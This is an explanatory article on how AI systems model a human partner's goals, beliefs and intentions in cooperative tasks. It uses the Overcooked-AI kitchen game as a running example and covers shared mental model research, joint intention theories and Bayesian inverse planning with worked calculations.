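# How AI systems model a human partner's intentions in cooperative tasks

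## What it means to model a partner's mind

Partner modelling is the study of how an artificial intelligence (AI) system can represent what its human partner wants, believes and is about to do. The system uses this representation, called a partner model, to choose its own share of the work. The research draws on psychology, the philosophy of action, robotics and machine learning, and much of the experimental work uses a small cooking game.

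The running example is one moment from that game. A human cook and an AI cook stand in the middle of a kitchen, with onions along the left wall and plates along the right. The pot holds two onions and needs a third. The human starts walking towards the onions, and the AI cook must decide whether to fetch an onion or a plate. If the human is going for the third onion, the AI cook should get a plate so that it is at hand when the soup is ready. If the human is only stepping out of the way, the pot still needs an onion and the AI cook should bring one.

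*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* built to study coordination between people and machines. A player has six actions: move up, down, left or right, wait, or "interact" with whatever the player faces. Three onions go into a pot and cook for 20 time steps. A player then puts the soup on a plate and carries it to the serving area, which earns 20 points for both players. Because they share the reward, as *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) stresses, neither cook can gain at the other's expense. They can still get in each other's way, because two players cannot occupy the same spot, according to the instructions for human players in *CooT* (2025).

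Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchen layouts that are difficult in different ways. In Cramped Room, the players easily collide. In Forced Coordination, neither player can serve a dish alone. In Counter Circuit, the best strategy, which is not obvious, is to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them round it. Nobody assigns roles in advance. According to the developers' description of the software on PyPI, *Overcooked-AI*, the players should divide the tasks "on the fly".

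A wrong expectation about the other player does more harm in a cooperative game than in a competitive one, as Carroll and colleagues illustrate with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the AI player plans for the worst case, which would give it 3 points, but the human makes a mistake and the AI player gets 7. In the cooperative tree, it picks the branch that yields 8 points if the human also chooses well, but the human makes a mistake and the result is 1 point, the worst possible outcome.

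### Mental models and theory of mind

A mental model is a simplified internal representation of a task, system or person, used to explain and predict it. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind uses a "small-scale model" of reality to predict events. *A Survey of Mental Modeling Techniques in Human–Robot Teaming* (Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes, 2020) traces the robotics literature back to him. Philip Johnson-Laird later built on the idea with a theory that people reason using models whose structure resembles that of the situation. For example, someone who hears that the onions are left of the pot and the plates are right of it can see in the model that the plates are right of the onions, without applying a rule of logic. Donald Norman, who writes on design, applied the term to users. A person's picture of how a device works guides what they do with it, even where the picture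 is incomplete or wrong.

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict what they will do. *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind* points out that an observer has no direct access to another mind, so the attribution is always an inference. Tabrez and colleagues criticize work on human-robot interaction for often treating "theory of mind" and "mental model" as interchangeable. A cook who knows how long soup takes has a mental model of the pot, but needs theory of mind to infer that a partner hasn't noticed the pot is full.

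### Belief, desire, goal and intention

A belief is something an agent takes to be true, and a desire is anything it wants, even if its desires conflict. A goal is a state of affairs the agent wants to bring about, such as having a soup served. An intention is a plan or course of action the agent has committed to, not just something it wants.

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) distinguishes intentions from desires by requiring that a person's intentions fit together into one plan that is consistent with what the person believes. A person can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today while knowing that there is time for only one, but it would be irrational to intend both. Bratman's reason is that intentions are parts of plans, which help people coordinate their activities over time and with each other, and a plan that nobody could carry out is useless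 for that purpose.

Both cooks share the goal of serving as many soups as possible, but ideally their intentions differ, with one planning to fetch the onion and the other the plate. If both intend to fetch the onion, they arrive at the pot with one onion too many and no plate. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of humanoid robots, distinguishes cooperation, which concerns the shared goal, from coordination, which concerns whether the participants' separate decisions are compatible. By these definitions, the cooks cooperate from the start of the game but still have to coordinate who fetches what.

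Philosophers disagree about whether intention is anything more than desire and belief, and the dispute matters in practice for designing a partner model. On the reductive view, which Bratman rejects, a complete list of the human cook's desires and beliefs would already include the cook's intention. Bratman replies that people often settle on plans in advance, sometimes by picking one of several conflicting options that they find equally attractive. Suppose the onion and the plate are equally far away and equally urgent. The cook's desires and beliefs then favour neither, but the cook has decided on the onion, and a partner model that doesn't represent that decision can do no better than even odds. Treating intention as a separate category therefore seems useful for predicting a teammate over the next few seconds, whether or not Bratman is right about the philosophy.

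Some intentions don't show in movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses "pure intending", in which a person has decided to do something but has taken no step towards it. An example is a cook who stands still beside a simmering pot, meaning to plate the soup when the timer ends. The entry also describes a rival tradition, going back to Elizabeth Anscombe, which holds that to intend an action is already to be on the way to doing it. This view fits a cook who is already moving better than one who is waiting.

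Beliefs matter because people act on what they think is true. Suppose the AI cook added the third onion while the human was looking elsewhere. The human still believes the pot holds two and walks left for another. The human's goal hasn't changed, and the intention makes sense given the belief, but the trip is useless. A partner model that combined the human's goal with the true state of the kitchen would predict a walk to the right, because the soup now needs a plate. The AI cook would then leave the plate to the human, and the finished soup would sit in the pot. If the model tracks the human's beliefs separately, it predicts the walk left, and the AI cook gets the plate itself.

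Similarly, when people think a teammate's mental model is wrong, they change their own plans or communicate, according to *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (2024). The six actions in Overcooked-AI don't include speech, so the AI cook has to change its plan. The game is also a mild test of responding to false beliefs, because both players can see the whole kitchen and a false belief can only come from inattention or a misreading.

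### What a partner model can contain

A model of a human partner's mind covers the human's goal, current plan, beliefs about the world, and abilities. When Carroll and colleagues paired a near-optimal planning program with a simulated human, the program's score dropped sharply. They attribute much of the drop to the fact that the program planned for a partner who moved optimally, but the simulated human played far more slowly. The model also covers habits, which are regularities that no goal explains, such as a preference for walking clockwise round the counter. Finally, it covers which jobs the human expects the AI to take and how far the human trusts it to finish them.

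*AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (2017) describes a search-and-rescue team that has to break open a door. The robot infers from the situation and its observations that its human teammate is about to break the door open, and it catches a board that could have hurt the person. It bases its prediction on a model of the person's capabilities and knowledge. In deciding to catch the board, it also considers the person's mental workload and what the person expects it to do.

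Adding entries to the list does not always improve the model. The AI cook must infer each entry from a few steps and pauses, and a confident mistake about the human's beliefs can do more damage than having no entry. If the kitchen is small and the human plays steadily, the AI cook may need to model only the human's current plan.

### Models of models

A first-order model is the AI's model of the human's goals, beliefs and plans. For example, it might include "the human intends to fetch an onion."

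A second-order model is the AI's model of what the human believes about the AI. If the AI cook has brought the plate for the last three soups, the human may expect it to do so again, and may be walking left for that reason. If the AI cook also turned left, it would disrupt a plan that relied on it to bring the plate. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Brooks and Szafir (2019) had people steer an avatar past a virtual agent in a grid world, and found that the participants' moves revealed information about how they viewed the agent.

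The sequence could continue with the AI's model of the human's model of the AI's model of the human, and so on, but in practice designers stop it early. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) avoided this regress in a driving simulation by assuming that the human driver knows the robot's plan, and admitted that this amounts to mind-reading.

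Team members have a shared mental model when their knowledge of the task and the team overlaps enough for each to anticipate the others. The idea comes from research on human teams. If both cooks know that whoever is nearer the onions fetches them, each can predict the other's next trip without reasoning much about the other's mind. A shared model requires common knowledge across the team, so one member's model of another is not enough. For example, the AI cook may have an accurate first-order model of the human while the human has no idea what the AI cook will do.

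### Two ways to predict the next move

A system can predict a person's next action without attributing any mental state to them, by learning from records of people playing which actions tend to follow which situations. Carroll and colleagues did this with behaviour cloning, in which a program learns to map each game state *s* directly to a probability for each action *a*, written P(a | s). If a kitchen has two onions in the pot and the player is facing left, the program might assign a high probability to another step left. It need not represent the onion as the player's goal to make this prediction.

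The alternative goes through attributed mental states. The system considers possible goals *g* and beliefs *b*, works out how a person with each combination would act, and weights the answers by how likely each combination is in view of the person's behaviour so far, *h*:

An AI system can predict a human partner's next action, a, by modeling the partner's goal, g, and beliefs, b. For each combination of g and b, it estimates how probable that combination is given the current state, s, and the interaction history, h. It multiplies this by the probability that a partner with that goal and those beliefs would take action a in state s, then sums the results over all combinations: P(a | s, h) = Σ P(a | s, g, b) × P(g, b | s, h).

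The system infers the weights from the partner's observed actions, through inverse planning or another method. In a kitchen task with many recorded games, the two approaches may give the same answer, and the direct one takes less computation.

If the cooks move to a new kitchen, with the onions on the right, a system that attributes mental states can keep what it has learned about the person, who wants soup and knows the recipe, and compute a new route. Whether a direct predictor still works depends on how its designers represented the situation. Carroll and colleagues' predictor received the player's distance and direction to the nearest onion, plate and pot, which would still make sense in the new kitchen, but also the player's absolute position, which would not. They trained a separate model for each layout, on about 16 recorded games each. The models sometimes got stuck, with two simulated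 players repeatedly walking into each other, until the researchers added a rule that forced a random move. They suggest theory of mind as one way to make such models generalise better.

But attributing mental states to a partner helps only if the assumptions behind them are roughly right, and the same paper gives a counterexample similar to the running example. The human stands near the plates and a finished soup, while the AI cook faces a second pot that is not yet full. An observer would guess that the human is about to pick up a plate, but the most efficient division of work would send the human for an onion and leave the finished soup to the AI cook. An AI cook that assumes its partner is optimal predicts that the human will turn round for the onion, so it goes for a plate itself and the two fail to coordinate. It is right about the human's goal but wrong about how people get from a goal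 to a plan.

Swamy and colleagues compared the two approaches in a driving simulation. A robot car drove in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes, and did best if it merged left in front of a simulated human driver. The theory-of-mind model assumed that the driver maximises a reward, a weighted sum of features such as making progress, staying in lane and avoiding other cars, and it learned the weights. The other model was a neural network that predicted the driver's movements directly. Both began with data from a human driving alone. The car using the theory-of-mind model merged in front from the start, because the model predicted that a driver who dislikes collisions would slow down for it. The network's initial data contained no examples of a driver reacting to another car, so the robot that relied on it waited for the human to pass. It reached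 the same performance only with about ten times as much data, including examples from the ideal manoeuvre. The theory-of-mind model also tended to transfer better when the researchers altered the simulated driver, for instance by making it plan only one step ahead.

This is decent evidence that attributing goals reduces the data a model needs, and that those goals carry over to new situations. But the drivers were simulated, and the researchers first built them to match the theory-of-mind model's assumptions exactly, then altered them. The researchers expect that with enough data, the direct predictor would usually outperform the theory-of-mind model.

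Training on a wider range of layouts is another way to prepare an agent for an unfamiliar kitchen. Carroll and colleagues conceded that an agent trained on arbitrary layouts might have to learn the general coordination habits that people use, even without a human model. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) used 6,000 generated layouts for training and tested the agents on five unseen ones, with a program that imitates human play as the partner. Such an agent might handle an unfamiliar kitchen well without explicitly representing what its partner wants.

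### What counts as understanding an intention

From here on, understanding a person's intention means correctly predicting what they will do, correctly explaining why, and responding in a way that suits the intention. This definition concerns what a system represents and does, and does not imply that the system is conscious.

A system can succeed at some of these without the others. The AI cook might predict the step to the left only because this player always goes left after serving, without modeling the player's goal of getting onions. That prediction can fail when the pot is already full. The AI cook might also predict both the trip and its purpose, but fetch an onion anyway. Work on language-model agents therefore separates literal theory of mind, which is predicting what a partner will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting to it. A suitable response can also come from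 a bad prediction. In one of the tests by Swamy and colleagues, the simulated driver was aggressive and wanted to stay ahead of the robot car. The theory-of-mind model wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down a good deal, so the robot merged in front. Over the whole drive, it scored higher than the robot with the direct predictor, because the mistaken prediction happened to make up for a planner that looked only a few steps ahead.

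Existing definitions of understanding tend to favour one of these achievements. In *Understanding Is a Process*, Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022) contrast definitions from cognitive science, based on using knowledge towards a goal, with definitions from education, based on interpretation and explanation. They object that both invite a single pass-or-fail test, which a system can pass and then fail when the conditions change slightly. They propose a series of probes instead, with particular attention to failures, and hold that the probes must be in natural language. That requirement seems too strict for a game without words, where an experimenter can fill the pot while the human cook is looking away, or swap the onions and the plates, and check whether the AI cook's predictions and choices change as they should. Questions in words are still the more direct way to find out how a system explains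 its partner's behaviour, provided that it can answer them and that its answers reflect what drives its choices.

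## Shared mental models and joint intention in human teams

Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993), in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, proposed that expert crews can coordinate while saying very little because their members have a shared mental model.

They distinguished four kinds of knowledge, which *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) describes as separate models that each member carries. The equipment model covers the tools and how they work, such as the soup's cooking time of 20 steps in the kitchen game. The task model covers procedures, possible outcomes and how to handle them, such as what to do when the pot is full. The model of teammates covers their abilities, habits and beliefs. The interaction model covers roles and communication, such as the rule for who fetches the onions. Later researchers often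 merge the four into a task model and a team model.

Only the last two kinds are about the partner, but a cook needs all four to predict what the partner will do. A cook who wrongly thinks soup takes ten steps will go for the plate too early, even if they know their partner well.

Suppose both cooks see the third onion go into the pot. Both know when the soup will be ready and that someone must then bring a plate, and both expect the cook nearer the plates to fetch it. One therefore goes for the plate while the other starts on the next soup, without communicating. Lim and Klein (2006) note that theorists expect this to help when time is short and there is little chance to talk. Bisbey and colleagues, in the *Journal of Expertise*, give the example of a surgical team whose nurses and physicians anticipate each other's needs and know whom to turn to when a problem arises. A team whose models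 are wrong or don't overlap may miss the signs of a problem or skip a step.

Team members usually have to talk to reach this point. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, call communication the foundation on which teams build a common understanding. They also report that high-performing teams ask fewer questions yet still get the information they need, and that teams tend to do better when members volunteer information. So the theory predicts that members will talk less during the work, though they may have talked a lot during earlier training or practice.

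### Similar models and accurate models

Two people's mental models are similar if they match each other, and accurate if they match the facts or an expert's judgement. For example, if soup takes 20 steps but two cooks both believe it takes ten, their models are similar but inaccurate. If one cook believes it takes ten and the other knows it takes 20, one model is accurate but the two are not similar.

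Sometimes teammates only need their mental models to be similar. Andrews and colleagues mention the convention of passing on the right in a hallway, which works because everyone expects it. Models of other things, such as how a plane handles, also need to be accurate. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, for example, two cooks who both think they should carry onions around the counter may coordinate smoothly and still score less than a pair who pass them across it.

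It would also be wasteful for everyone in a team of specialists to have the same knowledge of the whole task, since a nurse doesn't need to know everything a surgeon knows. The psychologist Nancy Cooke therefore proposed finer measures. One tests members only on the knowledge their own role requires, and another tests them on their teammates' roles. Cooke found that teams often improve on the second measure as they work together, and that this improvement correlates with better performance. Other research studies transactive memory, in which members know different things and also know who knows what. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010), treat it as a counterpart to shared mental models, because it concerns how knowledge is distributed among members rather than how much of it they share.

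### How researchers measure the overlap

Researchers ask questions or watch behaviour, and build their own model of the person's model.

The most structured method uses relatedness ratings. Researchers analyse the task and list its main concepts, such as "third onion", "timer" and "plate". Each team member, working alone, rates how closely each pair of concepts is related, which means 45 ratings for ten concepts. An algorithm converts each person's ratings into a network that links related concepts, and a second calculation measures how similar two people's networks are. With concept maps, members arrange actions into an order or diagram, and researchers count the links the diagrams share. Questionnaires are simpler, since the score can be the share of questions that two teammates answer identically, but they show only what people think about each item, not how they connect the items.

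Researchers can also question people during the task. In engineer Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, the experimenter pauses a simulation and asks participants about its current state. In the kitchen game, an experimenter could freeze the screen and ask both players who will fetch the next plate. The answers reveal expectations when they matter, but Andrews and colleagues caution that the answers also depend on attention and working memory, not just the underlying mental model. A player who knows the division of labour may answer wrongly because they lost track of the pot.

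All of these methods capture only what the researcher thought to ask. The questions can also change what they measure by drawing a player's attention to something the player had never considered.

### Evidence from human teams

Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a PC flight-combat simulation. They used relatedness ratings to measure the overlap in each pair's task models and team models separately. Pairs with more overlap of either kind worked together better and performed better. As the theory predicts, team process (what the partners did together, such as coordinating) statistically accounted for the whole link between overlap and performance.

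The effects were probably small. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) lists a study of 56 groups that matches this experiment in size and network-based method, with correlations of .17 for process and .14 for performance.

Their meta-analysis combined 23 studies with 1,511 groups in total. After a correction for measurement error, the similarity of members' models correlated .33 with team performance, which corresponds to about a tenth of the variation in performance between teams. They estimate that it would take 106 unpublished studies with null results to bring the figure down to .05. The correlation with team process was weaker, at .22, and differed so much between studies that the estimated range for most of them ran from −.06 to .50. Part of the reason was the method of measurement:

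| How researchers elicited the models | Correlation with team process | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness ratings | .27 (271 groups) | .23 (483 groups) |
| Concept maps or card sorting | .17 (208 groups) | .31 (411 groups) |
| Questionnaires | −.05 (302 groups) | .39 (566 groups) |
| All studies | .22 (1,238 groups) | .33 (1,363 groups) |

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus conclude that how people organise their knowledge predicts how they work together, while the content of that knowledge predicts only how well they perform. They also warn against fine comparisons between methods, because some rows are based on very few studies.

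The questionnaire results do not fit the theory well. If overlap helps because it improves coordination, a measure that predicts performance should also predict coordination. Agreement on a questionnaire may be partly a result of success, as members of a team that is doing well come to see things the same way. Peterson, Mitchell and colleagues (2000) give some reason to consider this in *Collective Efficacy and Aspects of Shared Mental Models as Predictors of Performance*. They followed student groups through a semester and found that groups with more confidence in their abilities early on had more agreement and accuracy later, but early agreement and accuracy did not predict later confidence. Groups with more shared models late in the semester got higher project grades. They tested several task and social processes that might explain this link, and none did.

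Field studies also differ in their findings about which knowledge teammates need to share. Lim and Klein studied 71 military combat teams and found that similarity in both task and team models predicted performance. Mathieu and colleagues studied 422 air traffic controllers in 43 Navy teams and found that shared task models predicted effectiveness on their own, but shared team models did so only in combination with shared task models. This suggests that designers of AI teammates may want to establish a shared understanding of the task before a shared understanding of each other.

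The other meta-analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus covers 65 studies and includes transactive memory as well as shared mental models. They found that team cognition, their term for both, still explained some of the variation in performance after they accounted for team behaviour and motivation. The association with performance seems solid, but its cause is less certain, and correlations across teams can't establish it.

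These studies measure what teammates know, whereas Markiewicz, Rahman and colleagues (2023) measured theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people are thinking. SciTechDaily's *Mindreading* (2025) describes how they tested over 400 people and paired them for communication games over Zoom. Each player had visual clues that the partner couldn't see, and the two had to combine them to solve a puzzle. High scorers cooperated more effectively with other high scorers than with low scorers. Cooperation failed more often among low scorers, and the researchers suggest that these players found it harder to align their thinking and recover from mistakes.

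So one player's good theory of mind was not enough to make up for a partner's weaker one. This is a concern for designers who hope to put all the theory of mind into the AI. But the study compared people who already differed in this ability, and other differences between them could have contributed to the result. The players also relied on each other's descriptions of hidden clues. In Overcooked-AI, where both players see everything, a partner's poor theory of mind might hurt performance less.

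### What it takes to act together

Shared knowledge doesn't guarantee joint action, since two cooks with identical models of the kitchen could each be making their own lunch. Philosophers, computer scientists and linguists have proposed conditions that would make the cooks' behaviour a joint activity, and the proposals differ most in what they require when something goes wrong.

Michael Bratman's *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992) extends to groups his view of intention as commitment to a plan. Each partner intends that they do the thing together through "meshing" subplans, which are individual plans that can all succeed at once. If both cooks plan to fetch the third onion, their subplans don't mesh, and each has reason to adjust. The partners needn't have the same motives, and they can leave details open. But their intentions must be common knowledge, meaning that both know of them, both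 know that both know, and so on. They must also be ready to support each other. If one cook can't get to the plates, the other should be willing to bring one, at least when that takes little effort.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque put more weight on communication. In *Teamwork* (1991), they define a joint persistent goal, in which the partners mutually believe that the goal is not yet achieved and that they all want to achieve it. Mutual belief has the same layers as common knowledge, but it can be false. The partners must keep the goal until they mutually believe that it has been achieved, that it is impossible, or that they no longer have a reason to pursue it. If one cook in a real kitchen discovers that the gas has run out, they can't simply give up on the soup, as they could if the goal were private. They must also try to make the failure mutually known, so that the partner doesn't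 go on chopping onions. Andrews and colleagues write that members must commit to informing one another of important events as well as to finishing the job.

Mutual belief is a strong requirement because it has endless layers. If messages can be lost, each confirmation needs its own confirmation, so no finite exchange can fully establish mutual belief. A working system has to stop at some point, for instance when the partner has acknowledged the original message.

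In *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* (1996), Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus developed the theory of SharedPlans to account for larger projects, which a group rarely plans in full before it starts. The members must mutually believe that they are following what Grosz and Kraus call a "recipe", a set of subactions that together accomplish the whole, even if the recipe is still incomplete. In a finished plan, some member or subgroup intends to do each subaction, and the others believe that this member or subgroup can do it, though they don't need to know how. Every member also intends *that* the whole project succeed, which is different from intending *to* do one's own part. This gives members a reason to keep out of each other's way and to offer help. When a subaction fails, the plan becomes incomplete again, and the group has to find another way to do it or someone else to take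 it on.

The psychologist Herbert Clark studied how people in conversation reach mutual belief and so build common ground, which is what they take themselves to know or believe together. According to *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989), a statement adds to common ground only after the listener gives evidence of understanding, such as a nod or a relevant reply, and both partners believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose. Because that level of understanding is sufficient, in practice they don't have to confirm an endless series of beliefs about each other's beliefs. If the evidence shows a misunderstanding, they repair it by asking, rephrasing or correcting before they go on. Researchers can study this process in the Map Task dialogues, in which one person guides another along a route although their maps differ.

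Later researchers applied the idea to teams and found that some kinds of talk do more than others to align members' mental models. Andrews and colleagues report a study of business simulations in which constructive conflict, where members argue out their different interpretations, was associated with more similar mental models, while simply building on each other's ideas was not. An AI teammate that always accepts the person's interpretation might therefore miss chances to learn where the two disagree.

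### Reasoning as "we"

In all of these accounts, each partner holds beliefs about the other, which raises the problem of models within models. *A Bayesian theory of mind approach to modeling cooperation and communication* (Stacy et al., 2024) reviews another approach, shared agency, in which each agent reasons from the viewpoint of the group. The agent works out what "we" should do, as though one mind controlled everybody, and then does its own part.

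The difficulty is that a group often has several equally good plans. In the kitchen, plan A sends the human for the onion and the AI cook for the plate, and plan B does the opposite. A model of this kind can treat the choice of plan as something to infer from everyone's behaviour:

P(plan | moves) ∝ P(moves | plan) × P(plan)

Suppose the two plans start out equally likely, and each cook moves in the direction the current plan requires with probability 0.8. The human steps left towards the onions, which raises the probability of plan A to 0.8. The AI cook then steps right towards the plates, which raises it to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Both cooks saw both steps, so if the human reasons the same way, they reach the same figure. A small accidental lead for one plan can therefore grow into a commitment without either cook having to consider what the other thinks they are thinking.

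The saving depends on the cooks having the same evidence and the same list of possible plans. An AI cook that assumes a common view will miss a false belief, such as that of the human who looked away while it added the third onion. The method also assumes that the person is thinking in terms of "we". If a player stops cooperating to explore the kitchen, the AI cook may interpret their moves as evidence that they favor a plan they never considered.

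### From human teams to teams with an AI

Andrews and colleagues examined how researchers had applied the concept of shared mental models to teams of people and AI systems. They concluded that inconsistent terms and the lack of an effective way to measure such models were hindering progress in the field. As of 2022, no experiment had measured a mental model shared between a person and an artificial agent, and no version of the concept had a quantitative link to better team performance.

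The closest attempts each left out part of the measurement. In 2017, Scheutz and colleagues designed a framework that would let robots represent their human teammates' knowledge and workload. Gervits and colleagues built a version in 2020, tested it with people and several robots in a virtual task, and reported a benefit for the team. But the robots shared their models with each other, and the study didn't measure what the people believed. Hanna and Richards (2018) asked people to rate how much understanding they shared with a virtual agent, and found that these ratings were associated with trust and performance. The ratings show that people felt understood, but those people may have been wrong.

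The review observes that an AI system can't easily complete a rating scale or sit for an interview, and recommends direct factual questions about the task and team as the most practical method for both partners. Language models can now do both, but their answers may not match the representations that drive their actions. Many AI systems also have fixed behaviour. If the AI cook always fetches the plates, the human can't negotiate a division of labour with it and has to learn what to expect. In that case, how accurately the human understands the AI matters more than whether their mental models converge, which makes people's models of their AI teammates a separate subject of study.

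Andrews and colleagues also object that Scheutz and Gervits treat a shared mental model as something that one teammate can possess, whereas the original theory describes a relation between teammates whose knowledge overlaps. A robot's detailed representation of the human doesn't establish that relation, because the human's own knowledge might be quite different.

The objection seems right about what "shared" means. However well the AI cook predicts the human, a human who can't predict the AI cook may still hesitate at the plates and sometimes pick one up just in case. In *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguish representing a partner's mental states from interacting in ways that align them, and say a group of people and AI systems needs both.

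The AI's representation may still be useful even if the human doesn't share it. If the human plays steadily and pays little attention to the partner, the AI cook can work around them, and the score may rise. This one-sided adaptation becomes fragile when the human is also trying to adapt, or when one of them learns that the plan has failed and the other needs to know.

Models can also be shared in a weaker or a stronger sense. Catholijn Jonker and colleagues, whose 2010 analysis Andrews and colleagues discuss, count two models as shared to the extent that they produce the same answers to relevant questions. Both cooks could meet this standard without either knowing that the other does. Bratman, like Cohen and Levesque, would also require the partners to know or believe that they agree. For a routine trip to the plates, matching answers are probably enough. If relying on each other carries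 some risk, as when one cook leaves a finished soup for the other to collect, each needs some confidence that the other expects the same thing.

To separate these possibilities, researchers could stop the game at intervals, ask both cooks who will fetch the next plate, and compare the answers with each other and with what happens. They would then tell half the human players the rule the AI cook follows and leave the AI cook unchanged. If the informed players' answers matched the AI cook's more often and their teams scored higher, the AI's partner model could not explain the difference, because it was the same in both groups.

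## Inferring goals and beliefs from actions

A planner starts from a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Inverse planning reverses this, inferring a person's goals or beliefs by finding which ones would make the observed actions a sensible plan. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed inverse planning as an account of how people understand each other. Researchers have since built the same mathematics into AI systems that watch people.

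### From actions to a goal

The method needs a list of possible goals, a prior probability for each, a planner, and a rule for how people choose actions. Suppose the AI cook considers two goals for the human, "onion" and "plate", and gives each a prior of 0.5.

The planner assigns a value Q(a, g) to each action a under each goal g. This value is the highest total score the person can get by starting with that action. If each step subtracts one point, the value is minus the number of steps in the trip. Suppose the onions are three steps to the left and the plates three steps to the right. For a cook who wants an onion, a step left has value −3, and a step right has value −5 because the cook then has to take one step back and the original three. For a cook who wants a plate, the values are reversed.

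The choice rule turns these values into probabilities:

P(a | g) = exp(β × Q(a, g)) / Σ exp(β × Q(a′, g))

The sum is over the person's possible actions, here left and right. This rule is called Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that a person chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to exp(β × value). With β = 1, a cook who wants an onion steps left with probability e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵), or 0.88, while a cook who wants a plate does so with probability 0.12.

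Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the probability of each observed action:

P(g | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | g) × … × P(aₙ | g)

After one left step, "onion" has a weight of 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 and "plate" has 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06. Dividing each weight by their total gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the evidence: 0.88 for "onion" and 0.12 for "plate". The second step starts one square further left, which changes all the values but leaves the gap between a good step and a bad one at two points. The choice rule depends only on that gap, so a second left step has the same probability under each hypothesis as the first, and it raises the posterior for "onion" to 0.98.

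Each left step multiplies the odds of "onion" by e², or about 7.4, and each right step divides them by the same amount, so a left step followed by a right step returns the odds to their starting value. The prior matters most at the start. If the human has usually fetched the plate and the AI cook gives "plate" a prior of 0.8, one left step raises the probability of "onion" from 0.2 to only 0.65.

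### What β does

The parameter β sets how much a single action changes the AI cook's estimate of the person's goal. With β = 0.5, the probability of "onion" is 0.73 after one left step and 0.88 after two, so two steps are needed to reach the probability that one step gave before. At β = 0, every action is equally likely under every goal, so watching the person doesn't change the estimate.

A high β makes the inference too sensitive to mistakes. At β = 3, if a human cook who wants an onion accidentally steps right, the probability of "onion" falls to about 0.002. The AI cook is then almost certain of the wrong goal, and it recovers only after the human takes more steps to the left.

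β depends on the units of value as well as on how rational a person is. If the penalty for each step were two points instead of one, β = 0.5 would give the results that β = 1 gives now. The best value of β also depends on what the planner leaves out. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, fitted this parameter to people's judgements about an agent in two puzzles. The best value was 0.125 in one puzzle and 2 in the other, even though the penalty for every action was one point in both. A designer therefore can't assume that a β tuned in one kitchen will suit another.

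### Inferring goals and beliefs together

People act on what they believe, so the planner should work out the value of each action in the world as the person sees it. The choice rule becomes P(a | g, b), where b is a belief, and the AI cook infers goal and belief as a pair:

P(g, b | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(g, b) × P(a₁ | g, b) × … × P(aₙ | g, b)

Suppose the AI cook has put the third onion in the pot, and the human may have been looking away. A second pot stands empty. The human wants either to finish the current soup or to start the next one, and believes that the first pot holds either two onions or three. The AI cook gives "finish" a prior of 0.8 and "three onions" a prior of 0.7, and treats them as independent. The step probabilities are the same as before, with β = 1:

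| Human's goal and belief | Prior | Probability of a left step | After one left step | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish this soup, believes two onions | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Finish this soup, believes three onions | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Start the next soup, believes two onions | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Start the next soup, believes three onions | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

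After two steps, the pair that was initially most likely is almost ruled out, and the probability that the human holds a false belief has risen from 0.30 to 0.67. The other three pairs all predict that the human will walk to the onions, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior, however many left steps the human takes. To tell these three apart, the AI cook needs a remark from the human or an action that the pairs predict differently, such as which pot the human carries the onion to.

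Beliefs also change during a longer task, so a full model updates them according to what the person could see. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that jointly infers a person's beliefs, desires and percepts (what they have perceived) from how they move through a space. For instance, if someone walks round a corner and then turns back, an observer may infer what they hoped to find there and that they saw it was missing.

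The 2009 and 2017 models belong to a family whose predictions closely match people's inferences, as Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues note in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues later made such a comparison in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024). They showed 100 people animations of a player in a maze. The player wanted one of four gems, some of them behind coloured doors that each needed a key of the same colour. Some keys lay in closed boxes, and the player knew what the boxes contained but the participants didn't. At several points the participants ticked the gems the player might want and rated statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1" from 1 to 7.

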